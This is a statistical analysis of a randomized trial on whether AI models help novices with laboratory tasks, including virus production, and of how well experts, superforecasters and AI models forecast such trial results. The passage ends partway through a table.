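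The AI arm did noticeably better at virus production, but fewer of its participants finished all three core tasks. In the AI arm, 14 people produced the virus and 12 succeeded at cloning, compared with 9 and 14 in the internet-only arm. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had finished all three tasks. Four people in the AI arm and five in the internet-only arm did so. If two more of the AI arm's virus producers had also succeeded at cloning, the AI arm would have come out ahead on the primary endpoint.

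Active Site makes a similar point, that one or two lucky participants can swing the main result. It adds that the individual tasks are better for detecting differences because their success rates are closer to 50%. That is true of cell culture, but cloning and virus production had success rates between 12% and 18%, so they are only a little less noisy than the main result.

### Signs of a modest benefit

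Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model treats AI's effects on the tasks as related, so the many successes in cell culture shift the estimate for cloning, where there were few. It also allows for some participants being better across all the tasks. For a typical task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the true ratio is above 1.

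Comparing the model with the forecasts requires a different number, because respondents were predicting success at all three core tasks. For that outcome, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and about a 78% chance of being above 1. This is almost exactly the ratio between the virologists' medians, but for the reasons above it would be a mistake to make much of the match.

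The researchers didn't plan the pooled estimate in advance. They tried four versions of the statistical model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates, and chose one by testing how well each predicted held-out data. The raw ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, and adding evidence from other tasks raised the estimate to 1.32. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps with laboratory work in general. But if cloning went badly for reasons specific to cloning, such as the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues later found in participants' conversations with the AI models, then success at cell culture is a poor guide to cloning, and pooling makes AI look more helpful than it was.

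Members of the AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average than the internet-only arm, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet-only arm. In the warm-up, the AI arm typically needed five attempts and the internet-only arm eight. But for the three core tasks together, the arms did not differ significantly in speed or number of attempts.

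Hong and colleagues then divided each of the four main tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. At every step except the last step of cloning, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached that step. In a second statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The AI arm's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. Some early steps also required very little. Reporting that one had begun counted as a step, and so did asking for materials, even the wrong ones. In cloning, the AI arm made its first requests sooner than the internet-only arm but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. AI seems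 to have helped novices get started, which is a real benefit, but starting is still far from producing a finished virus.

Both common summaries of the trial are fair. "No significant difference" describes the result of the test the researchers chose in advance, in which four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, too few to say much more. "A modest benefit" is a best guess from everything they measured, including tasks on which many more people succeeded. It is consistent to think that AI probably helped a little and that the trial was too small to show it on the hardest measure.

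The trial can't rule out that AI doubles novices' success, so it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. Nor does it establish the estimated 42% improvement, because the interval around that estimate includes the possibility of no benefit. Even if the modest benefit is real, the forecasts were too high. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks, and about 5% did.

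### The trial team's own forecast

To decide how many people to recruit, the researchers had also made a prediction, listed in the table of forecasts as the planning assumption. It seems fair to treat it as a forecast by the people who knew the trial best, because the figures came from simulations based on pilot work, and Hong and colleagues write that expert advice and pilot testing had led them to expect easier tasks. Planning figures aren't always sincere forecasts. A team may instead plan around the smallest effect it would care about, or around an optimistically large one, because large effects need fewer participants.

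The team's forecast was less accurate than the median survey response for both arms and had the largest gap between them. For the internet-only arm, the team assumed success rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in cloning and 42% in virus production. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, the chance of succeeding at all three would be 13%. The team also assumed that people who did well at cell culture would tend to do well at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%. For the AI arm, it assumed success rates of 58%, 85.5% and 63% on the same tasks.

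Hong and colleagues' planning figures for cell culture were good. They assumed that 53% of the internet-only arm would succeed, and 55% did, while the AI arm did better than planned. Their paper nevertheless says that cell culture success without AI was "much higher at baseline than anticipated", which is hard to reconcile with the 53% figure. Virus production was much harder than they expected, with success rates of 12% and 18% instead of 42% and 63%. Their least accurate prediction was for cloning, where they expected AI to help most, by 27 percentage points. It was the only task on which the AI arm did worse than the internet-only arm.

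### What the trial could have detected

A trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, depends on the completion rates as well as the number of participants. Each forecast of those rates therefore implies a different power for the same trial.

Under the planning assumption, with 75 people in each arm, about 14 people should finish in the internet-only arm and 30 in the AI arm, a gap of 16. A gap of roughly nine would be significant under the one-sided test that the team originally planned. Chance typically moves the gap up or down by about five people, so it would only occasionally fall below nine. This gives the trial a power of about 90%, which was the team's target.

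With the survey's overall medians of 12% and 27%, the expected numbers are 9 and 20. The gap is now 11, and it has to be at least about eight to be statistically significant. It would fall short of eight by chance about a quarter of the time, so the power is roughly 75%, or nearer 70% under Fisher's exact test, which the team eventually used. A forecaster who accepted these medians should have expected a significant result, but without much confidence.

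By the same calculation, the trial would have had about 44% power if the superforecasters' medians had been exactly right, and about 36% if the virologists' had been. A null result was therefore more likely than not under either forecast, so it was only weak evidence against them. The number of people who finished was stronger evidence, above all in the AI arm, where the superforecasters' median implied that 12 would finish and the virologists' implied 31, but only 4 did.

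Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's power afterwards, using the completion rate observed in the internet-only arm. They found about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Odds compare successes with failures, so 5 people finishing and 71 not finishing gives odds of 5 to 71. Doubling those odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. The calculation adds information beyond the trial's p-value because the team took only the internet-only rate from the data and chose the effect sizes separately. Researchers often warn against calculating power after a trial because, when the observed effect is used, the result only restates the p-value.

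If AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would have failed to detect the effect nearly two-thirds of the time. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 350 people in each arm, more than four times as many as the trial had. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, plus more than a year's work by a team of four.

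## Scoring the forecasts and separating error from chance

Most forecasts for the AI arm were far too high, but a small trial can produce an unusual result by chance. Someone who gave a wide range around the overall median of 27% made a smaller mistake than someone who was sure of that number, but the group medians don't show how wide anyone's range was.

A forecast is accurate if it is close to what happened, and informative if it is narrow enough to rule things out. A forecast of "between 0% and 100%" can't be wrong, but it isn't informative. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, which takes many forecasts to judge. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) gives the example that it should rain on about 20% of the days when a forecaster says there is a 20% chance of rain. For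 forecasts given as ranges, about half of all outcomes should fall between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles.

A good score doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) points out that, under the standard rules, a forecaster who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same score for heads as for tails. The total after 1,000 tosses would therefore be the same if the coin landed heads 500 times or every time, although in the second case the forecaster's calibration would be terrible.

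### Scoring a range of values

The usual way to score quantile forecasts is the quantile loss, also known as pinball loss. Call one of the forecaster's values *q*, the stated chance that the outcome falls below it *α*, and the actual outcome *x*. The loss for that value is:

- *α* × (*x* − *q*) if the outcome is above the value
- (1 − *α*) × (*q* − *x*) if the outcome is below it

The forecaster's score is the average loss over all the values. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. For the median, where *α* is 0.5, the loss is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome. For the 25% value, a point of overshoot adds three times as much to the loss as a point of undershoot, because the forecaster gave the outcome only a one-in-four chance of being lower.

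The table scores four invented forecasts of the AI arm's completion rate against the actual 5.2%.

| Forecast | 25% value | 50% value | 75% value | Loss on each value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and wrong | 24% | 27% | 30% | 14.1, 10.9, 6.2 | 10.4 |
| Wide, same median | 10% | 27% | 45% | 3.6, 10.9, 9.95 | 8.15 |
| Wide and roughly right | 4% | 10% | 25% | 0.3, 2.4, 4.95 | 2.55 |
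| Narrow and right | 4% | 6% | 8% | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.47 |

The first forecaster's 25% value was 18.8 points too high, which gives a loss of 0.75 × 18.8 = 14.1. The second had the same median but expressed more uncertainty, and scored somewhat better. The third's total loss was about a quarter of the first's, and most of it came from a 75% value far above the outcome. The last forecaster avoided this loss by giving a narrow range near the outcome.

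Quantile loss is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by reporting something other than what they believe. The documentation for scoringutils, a software package for scoring forecasts, describes this as a rule that nobody can cheat. If a forecaster believes there is a 75% chance that the outcome will be below 20%, reporting 21% as the 75% value instead of 20% would add 0.25 to the loss if the outcome is lower (a 75% chance) and subtract 0.75 if it is higher (a 25% chance). Weighted by these probabilities, each effect is 0.19, so they cancel.

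The average score gives more weight to values near the median than to values in the tails, according to *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a paper on electricity demand. This is a weakness for biosecurity, where people often care most about unlikely, extreme results. Scoring the tails separately doesn't help much when there are few outcomes, because those scores are very noisy.

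### The institute's S-score

Parry and colleagues ranked their respondents by "S-scores" across the 12 questions that the trial could answer. They say these scores reward accurate and informative quantile forecasts, but they don't give a formula. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the S-scores in a different Forecasting Research Institute study, in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. Their S-score is exactly the average quantile loss above, taken over the 25%, 50% and 75% values, and they cite *Evaluating Quantile Assessments* (Jose and Winkler, 2009) as its source. The uplift survey almost certainly used the same rule, though perhaps with other quantiles. Some software doubles the loss, which changes the scores but doesn't affect the ranking.

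Combining the 12 scores is harder than calculating them because each score is in the units of its question. If one question asks for a percentage and another for a number of days, a miss of 20 days counts four times as much as a miss of 5 percentage points, for no good reason. Karvetski and colleagues avoided this by ranking forecasters within each question and averaging the ranks. Parry and colleagues don't list their 12 questions or explain how they put the scores on a common scale, so readers can't easily tell whether one or two questions dominated the ranking.

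### Could so few successes be luck?

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible number of successes when each person in an arm succeeds or fails independently. If the true completion rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes among *n* people is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*, times *p* to the power *k*, times (1 − *p*) to the power *n* − *k*. Adding the chances for 0 to 5 successes among 76 people gives the chance that the internet-only arm would do as badly as it did, or worse. For the AI arm, the sum runs from 0 to 4 successes among 77 people.

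| Source of the assumed rates | Internet-only rate | Chance of 5 or fewer | AI-arm rate | Chance of 4 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 9.4% | 27% | 1 in a million |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 43% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Biosecurity experts | 10–20% | 0.1–22% | 20–40% | 1 in 4,000 at most |
| Virologists | 30% | 1 in 2 million | 40% | below 1 in 100 billion |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 0.2% | 40.4% | below 1 in 100 billion |

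The trial doesn't clearly rule out the respondents' overall median forecast of 12% for the internet-only arm. If that had been the true rate, about one trial in eleven would still have had five or fewer successes. The result is well within the range expected under the superforecasters' forecast of 8%. In the AI arm, chance is a poor explanation for any of the misses, including the superforecasters'.

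These figures assume that participants' results were independent. Participants needn't have been equally able, since the calculation is the same for people drawn at random from a large pool with that average chance of success. But they shared a laboratory and a stock of materials, so a weak batch could have held back a whole arm. If shared conditions typically moved the AI arm's true rate about five points above or below 16%, four or fewer successes would occur about 4% of the time, ten times as often as in the table. With an average of 27% and typical swings of about six points, the chance would be roughly 1 in 1,600. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' figure starts to look defensible, but the overall median still doesn't.

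Dropouts could also explain part of the gap between the forecast and the result, because Hong and colleagues counted them as not finishing. A forecaster who forgot about them might have meant 16% of the 64 people in the AI arm who attended regularly. All four finishers were among those 64. If the true rate were 16%, four or fewer of the 64 would finish in 1.7% of trials. If it were 27%, that would happen in about one in 39,000 trials.

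The table tests only whether particular completion rates could have been true, not whether a forecaster's whole answer was reasonable. A forecaster with a median of 27% might also have given a 10% chance to a result below 6%, and so allowed for what happened. Parry and colleagues report the groups' medians but not the lower values that respondents gave for each arm, so readers can't tell how many respondents considered a result this low a real possibility.

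### Did superforecasters beat the experts?

Chance could have affected this comparison through which novices took part in the trial and which forecasters answered the survey. The effect of the novices is easier to assess. The virologists' median would have been closer than the superforecasters' only if at least 15 novices had finished in the internet-only arm, or at least 22 in the AI arm. The actual numbers were five and four, so a few more finishers in either arm wouldn't have changed which group was closer.

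It's less clear that another 17 virologists and another 30 superforecasters would have given similar answers. Parry and colleagues used t-tests to check whether the groups' forecasts differed by more than chance. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave a p-value of 0.065 for the AI arm and 0.179 for the internet-only arm. Comparing superforecasters with the biosecurity experts and virologists together gave 0.239 for the AI arm and 0.727 for the internet-only arm. None of these is below the usual 0.05. Even the lowest is less impressive than it looks, since four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.065 or less about 24% of the time if there were no real differences. (These four aren't independent, so that figure is only a rough guide.)

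Parry and colleagues report medians beside these p-values, but a standard t-test compares means. For the internet-only arm, the median forecast was 8.2% among superforecasters and 20% among experts, a large gap despite the p-value of 0.727. A few very high forecasts could explain this. If 24 superforecasters had said 8% and the other six had said 80%, their median would be 8% but their mean would be 22.4%. If every expert had said 20%, the superforecasters would then have had a lower median but a higher mean. A test based on the rank order of the forecasts would be better here because a few extreme answers affect it less. The published p-values are weak evidence that the groups differed, but they aren't good evidence that there was no difference.

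Parry and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the respondents, allowing repeats, to see how much a result depends on who happened to answer. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians for both arms, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems generous, since it may have failed in almost a quarter of the samples. The check is demanding, though, because a sample fails if any two neighbouring groups swap places in either arm. A separate percentage for each pair of groups would show which part of the ordering is uncertain.

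The best evidence for a difference is in another of their footnotes, which reports that the 15 respondents with the best S-scores were 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If those 15 places had gone to respondents at random, superforecasters would have taken at least 10 about 1.6% of the time, and virologists would have taken none about 1.5% of the time. The evidence that superforecasters did better than biosecurity experts is weaker, because with 30 people in each of these two groups, superforecasters would get at least 10 of the 15 places about 12% of the time by chance. Parry and colleagues say that their cut-off at the top 20% was arbitrary and that they tried others, so these percentages probably make the pattern look a little stronger than it is.

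Superforecasters therefore probably predicted this trial better than virologists did. They may also have predicted it better than the biosecurity experts, but chance could easily explain that gap. It is much harder to tell whether superforecasters are better at predicting uplift trials in general, because so few people succeeded in this one. A group that habitually gives low forecasts would have scored better than the others without any special insight into novices or AI.

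Superforecasters' caution has also led to errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in a tournament on long-term risks, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. Those questions included scores on AI benchmarks, where models improved faster than expected, whereas AI helped less than expected in the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues are right not to draw a firm conclusion about forecasting skill from what they call "a single, somewhat noisy result".

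### Twelve questions from one trial

Ranking respondents on 12 questions may be less of an improvement over using one than it seems, because the answers to all 12 came from the same 153 people in the same laboratory. This concern applies even if scores measure expertise, which is disputed. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, supports the general idea that scores over multiple forecasts offer insight into a person's expertise. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* argues that scoring rules for individual variables weren't designed to evaluate experts and generally don't suit that purpose.

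Many of the trial's results were bound to be correlated, since virus production depended on cell culture. Active Site describes the chance of finishing all three core tasks as a product of the chances for each task, so a surprise in one task also affects the main result. Forecasters' errors are correlated too, because someone who thinks undergraduates learn laboratory work quickly will probably be too optimistic about several tasks.

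If the 12 questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave a 90% range for each would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing all 12 outcomes fall outside those ranges. If the questions all depended on a single fact, such as how hard novices find laboratory work, that chance would be one in ten. Twelve misses would therefore be strong evidence of poor forecasting if the questions were independent, but could easily be bad luck if they all depended on the same fact.

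The real questions were partly correlated. The trial team's planning figure for cell culture without AI was nearly right, while its figure for virus production was far too high, so one fact didn't determine every answer. A standard approximation is that 12 questions with an average correlation of *r* carry as much information as 12 / (1 + 11*r*) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, to pick an illustrative value, that would be 1.8 questions. Surveying more than 77 people wouldn't fix this, because they would all still have been forecasting one trial.

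To judge calibration, the organizers would need forecasts of separate trials. Suppose a forecaster gives one 90% range per trial, and the organizers want to know whether those ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time or only 70%. With 25 trials, they could call the forecaster overconfident after six or more misses. They would then wrongly flag a calibrated forecaster about 3% of the time and catch the overconfident one about 81% of the time. Eight trials, with a threshold of three or more misses, would be enough to catch someone whose 90% ranges contain the outcome only half the time.

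Comparing groups could take even longer. If superforecasters' median were closer than the experts' in 70% of trials, it would take nearly 40 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that they win more than half the time. (This counts only wins and losses. Using the size of each miss could shorten the wait if one group were usually much closer.)

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so 25 trials at that price would cost almost $48 million. The trials would also need to use different tasks or models, because otherwise many of the same surprises would recur. Forecasters who had seen novices struggle in the first few trials would probably lower their later forecasts, so the final record would partly measure how well people learn from results.

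## How well people predict trial results in other fields

There have been too few uplift trials to show how large forecasting errors normally are, but social scientists have been forecasting one another's experiments for about a decade. Many of those forecasts are on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite people to predict its results before they are out. Most surveys take 5 to 20 minutes, and the studies' topics range from cash grants in Iraq to laptop repairs.

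*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects, which researchers posted from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects, but the average forecast was still quite predictive. Treatments that people expected to work well tended to work better than those they doubted.

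Both findings can be true because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If people forecast effects of 4, 8 and 12 points for three treatments and the results are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is four times too high. Those forecasts would be very useful for choosing which treatment to test, but a trial that used them to decide how many participants to recruit would be far too small to detect the real effects.

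The true overestimate could be larger, because 34 projects have no results. If researchers who find no effect take longer to write it up, the missing projects will tend to be the ones where forecasters were most wrong. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports a similar bias outside this platform: behavioural scientists systematically overestimate how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings replicate.

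### Optimism that survives bad news

The experiment mentioned earlier, on whether forecasters respond to news of insignificant results, suggests that reminding people that trials often fail doesn't stop them from overestimating effects. The 280 forecasters were mostly political scientists at universities, with some staff from a Pakistani research institute. They predicted the effects of a trial in which provincial politicians in Pakistan sent recorded phone messages to voters. Neither the pilot nor the full trial found that the messages changed what voters thought of the politicians or the government. The average forecasts were nearly always too high, often by a factor of more than five, and they stayed too high among people who knew that the pilot had found nothing.

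The forecasters also predicted what share of the people who picked up the phone would answer a question from their politician. Among forecasters who said they knew little about this kind of research, those who had seen the pilot's results gave forecasts 16 percentage points lower than those who hadn't. Among those who said they knew the field well, the difference was less than half a point. The order of the questions may explain some of this, because the people who saw the pilot's results had also already forecast the messages' effects, and this was only one trial. Still, about half of randomized trials in economics produce null results, so a null result here shouldn't have seemed unlikely, even without the pilot.

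### Which experts predict well

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had much cleaner data on individual experts in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to do a dull task under 18 different conditions, such as a higher piece rate or a comparison with other workers. Each condition had about 550 people, so chance had little effect on the results. The researchers showed three of the results to 208 economists and psychologists and asked them to predict the other 15.

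The experts' average forecast was off by about 5% of the typical score, and its correlation with the results was 0.77. Individual experts did worse, with an average error of 8%. None of the usual signs of expertise went with greater accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics. Having written a paper on the topic made no difference. The experts had instead expected the most cited among them to do best.

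Experts beat non-experts at predicting the size of the results. MBA students were clearly less accurate than experts, and online workers were much less accurate. The experts' advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope looked only at how well people ranked the conditions from least to most effective. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average forecast. The online workers were good at predicting which conditions would make people do more work, even though they misjudged how much work people would do overall.

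The larger data set shows mostly the same pattern. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in the study's own field didn't help. So it is not very surprising that virologists did badly at predicting the Active Site trial. The comparison is limited, though, because anyone can imagine what would motivate a bored online worker, but few people can picture a novice trying to assemble pieces of DNA. Some laboratory knowledge must help with that, even if more of it doesn't help further.

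Past accuracy predicts how well someone will forecast better than credentials do. People who did well on one study on the platform tended to do well on others, and a panel of motivated repeat forecasters beat the rest. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on some of the questions to pick out the most promising fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the academic experts by 15% on the other questions. Organizers of an uplift forecast could identify strong forecasters in a similar way by including a few practice questions about finished trials that respondents are unlikely to know.

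Averaging forecasts also helps. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, and averaging just five experts brought a large improvement. As a rough illustration, suppose that each expert's error has a part shared by all the experts and a personal part, and that the shared error is typically 5% and the total 8%. Squared errors add, so the typical personal error is √(64 − 25), or about 6%. Averaging five people divides the square of the personal error by five, which leaves a total error of √(25 + 39/5), or about 5.7%. Averaging all 208 experts only reduces it to 5%, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, which includes any optimism the experts have in common.

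### The trial of software developers

The closest parallel involving AI is a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, in which 16 experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the team randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, then measured how long the task took. They also asked the developers, outside economists and outside AI researchers to predict how much AI would change completion times.

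| | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| AI researchers' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| **Result** | **119** |

All three groups predicted that AI would save time, but it slowed the developers down. The 95% interval for the result ran from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown was probably not just noise. The developers' forecast was the closest, perhaps because they knew the projects, but even after doing the work they believed that AI had saved them time. This is a good reason not to rely on participants' impressions in an uplift study.

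The trial is weak evidence about how much AI helps novices, because someone who has worked on a project for years has less to learn from a chatbot than someone who has never done lab work. It is stronger evidence about forecasters, since it shows that economists and AI researchers can make the same large error in the same direction.

METR has since found signs that the result changed with newer tools. It began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The economists' forecast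 was badly wrong about the tools of early 2025, but part of the error may have been expecting a speedup too soon.

### Could an AI model join the panel?

If human experts are this unreliable, organizers might ask AI models instead. The evidence on whether models predict experiments better than people varies a lot with the kind of experiment. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and a group of human experts on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got between 14% and 26% right and the experts about 20%, so some models beat the experts, but none was accurate enough to plan research around.

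The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Both rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

This seems to conflict with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that confident forecasters on the prediction platform were less accurate. But in a post, Vivalt (2025) attributes that finding to overconfident individuals, whom the platform can track across studies. Someone can be too sure of everything and still know which questions are harder. So it makes sense to ask forecasters which parts of a trial they find most predictable, but not to give extra weight to the most confident people.

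AI models have done better in other fields. In a 2024 test described in The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, models scored 81.4% and neuroscientists 63.4% at predicting whether experiments had come out as the researchers expected. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, by then an old model, simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts and, like those forecasts, systematically overestimated effect sizes.

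Newer models seem to have less of this problem. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. To compare different outcomes, Vivalt expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much the outcome varies between people. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers.

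These models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. For five of the six, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, compared with 65% for GPT-5.1, the oldest. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, a pattern Sehwag and colleagues had looked for in their models but not found. Models may have improved, or economics trials with detailed plans may be easier to judge than chemistry experiments. Vivalt didn't ask human forecasters the same questions, so the study doesn't show that AI is more accurate than they are.

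AI models and superforecasters have been compared directly on general forecasting, but the result is disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the best models have about caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so newer models are being compared with two-year-old human results. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

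None of these tests involved predicting how well novices would do in a laboratory. Even so, an AI model could reasonably join the panel for the next uplift trial, as long as the organizers report its forecast separately and count each model once. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of 97%, so asking one model 50 times is not equivalent to asking 50 people. The model should have no web access while it forecasts. It should also get the trial's full protocol, since Vivalt found that longer study descriptions tended to go with more accurate forecasts. Unlike in economics trials, the model might be predicting its own usefulness, and nobody knows whether that makes its forecast better or worse.

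### A rule for shrinking forecasts

The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends averaging even a small group of forecasts, giving more weight to people with a good record, and shrinking the result towards a realistic benchmark. With a record of past trials, the shrinking can follow a simple formula:

*corrected effect = average past result + b × (new forecast − average past forecast)*

Here *b* is the slope of a line fitted through past forecasts and results. Suppose that past forecasts averaged 10 percentage points, the results averaged 4, and the slope is 0.5. A new forecast of 16 points, which is 6 above the average forecast, then becomes 4 + 0.5 × 6, or 7 points. Starting from the average past result corrects for the usual optimism. Multiplying by the slope corrects for unusually high forecasts often being high partly by mistake. If the slope were zero, the forecasts would contain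 no information, and the best guess would always be 4.

For three recent models in Vivalt's study, the slopes were between 0.86 and 0.90, so those forecasts needed little shrinking. The same figure would be wrong for people. Human forecasts of the Pakistani trial were often more than five times too high, and those of the developer trial had the wrong sign, which no positive multiplier could correct.

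Uplift trials have no such record of forecasts yet, so the size of any correction is a judgment. Halving the forecast gap between the arms seems a sensible stopgap. The internet-only completion rate shouldn't be halved, because it isn't an effect of AI. If Active Site's team had halved its expected gap from 21.6 percentage points to 10.8, it would have calculated a power of about 46% with 75 people in each arm, instead of 90%. Reaching 90% would have required about 270 people in each arm, for a total of nearly $7 million at the trial's actual cost per person.

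Carrying this over from social science calls for caution. A repeated trial of phone messages tests the same messages, but AI models keep changing, so a slope fitted to trials of older models could shrink forecasts for newer ones too much. METR's second experiment suggests this could happen quickly. Unlike the outcomes of most social science trials, success in laboratory work also depends on several stages, and small gains at each can compound. If AI raised the chance of success from 40% to 50% on each of three independent tasks, the share of people finishing all three would nearly double, from 6.4% to 12.5%.

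The halving should also apply only to the central estimate. A forecaster who expects a gap of 10 points may see a 5% chance of a gap above 40 points. A record of average optimism is a good reason to lower the 10-point estimate, but it is very little reason to lower the 5% chance. Biosecurity researchers most want a trial to detect large effects.

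## Why forecasters expected too much

The median forecast was that 27% of the AI arm would finish all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Respondents were off by about 22 percentage points because they overestimated both how easy the tasks would be for novices, with or without AI, and how much AI would help. People in other fields also tend to overestimate the effects of what they study, so some of the error about AI's effect may have nothing to do with biology.

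### Two mistakes in one forecast

Parry and colleagues asked about both arms, so we can estimate how much each mistake contributed. The calculation uses an odds ratio, which here is the odds of finishing with AI divided by the odds of finishing without it.

1. The median forecast for the internet-only arm was 12%, which gives odds of 12/88, or 0.136.
2. The median forecast for the AI arm was 27%, which gives odds of 27/73, or 0.370.
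3. Dividing 0.370 by 0.136 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, the typical belief about how much AI would help.
4. In the trial, 5 people in the internet-only arm finished and 71 didn't, so the true odds without AI were 5/71, or 0.070.
5. Multiplying 0.070 by 2.7 gives odds of 0.191, which convert back to a rate of 0.191/1.191, or 16%.

Someone who knew exactly how hard the tasks were, but shared the typical belief about how much AI helps, would therefore have predicted 16%. Misjudging the tasks accounts for about 11 points of the error (from 27% to 16%), and misjudging AI's help accounts for about another 11 (from 16% to 5.2%). The risk ratio gives a similar answer here, but odds ratios are safer because they can never push a rate above 100%.

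The even split depends on which mistake we correct first. Applying the trial's odds ratio of 0.78 to the forecast of 12% gives 9.6%. Correcting the belief about AI first therefore removes 17 points and leaves only 4 for the difficulty of the tasks. Neither order is more correct, because the two mistakes multiply each other, so we can say only that misjudging AI accounts for somewhere between half and four-fifths of the error.

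The table repeats the calculation for the other forecasts. Each range covers both orders.

| Forecast | Implied odds ratio | Error for the AI arm (points) | From task difficulty | From AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 2.7 | 22 | 4–11 | 11–17 |
| Superforecasters | 2.2 | 11 | 1–3 | 8–10 |
| Virologists | 1.6 | 35 | 20–30 | 5–15 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 2.9 | 35 | 10–23 | 12–25 |

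Superforecasters were wrong almost entirely about AI, and virologists mostly about novices, whichever order we use. So the two groups probably need different explanations.

These figures have the same weakness as the ratios of medians discussed earlier, so perhaps no respondent believed the odds ratio was exactly 2.7. Parry and colleagues could fix this by calculating each respondent's figure and then taking the median.

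Chance also contributed, since only four people in the AI arm finished. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all five tasks gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, which would put the AI arm's completion rate at 8.7%. If that is closer to the truth, 11 of the 22 points came from underestimating the difficulty of the tasks, a little over 7 from overestimating AI's help and 3.5 from chance.

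### The task where AI disappointed

Parry and colleagues don't report forecasts for the separate tasks, but the trial team's planning figures show where at least one set of forecasters went wrong about AI. The table compares those figures, converted to odds ratios, with the results. The intervals are approximate.

| Task | Planned odds ratio | Observed odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
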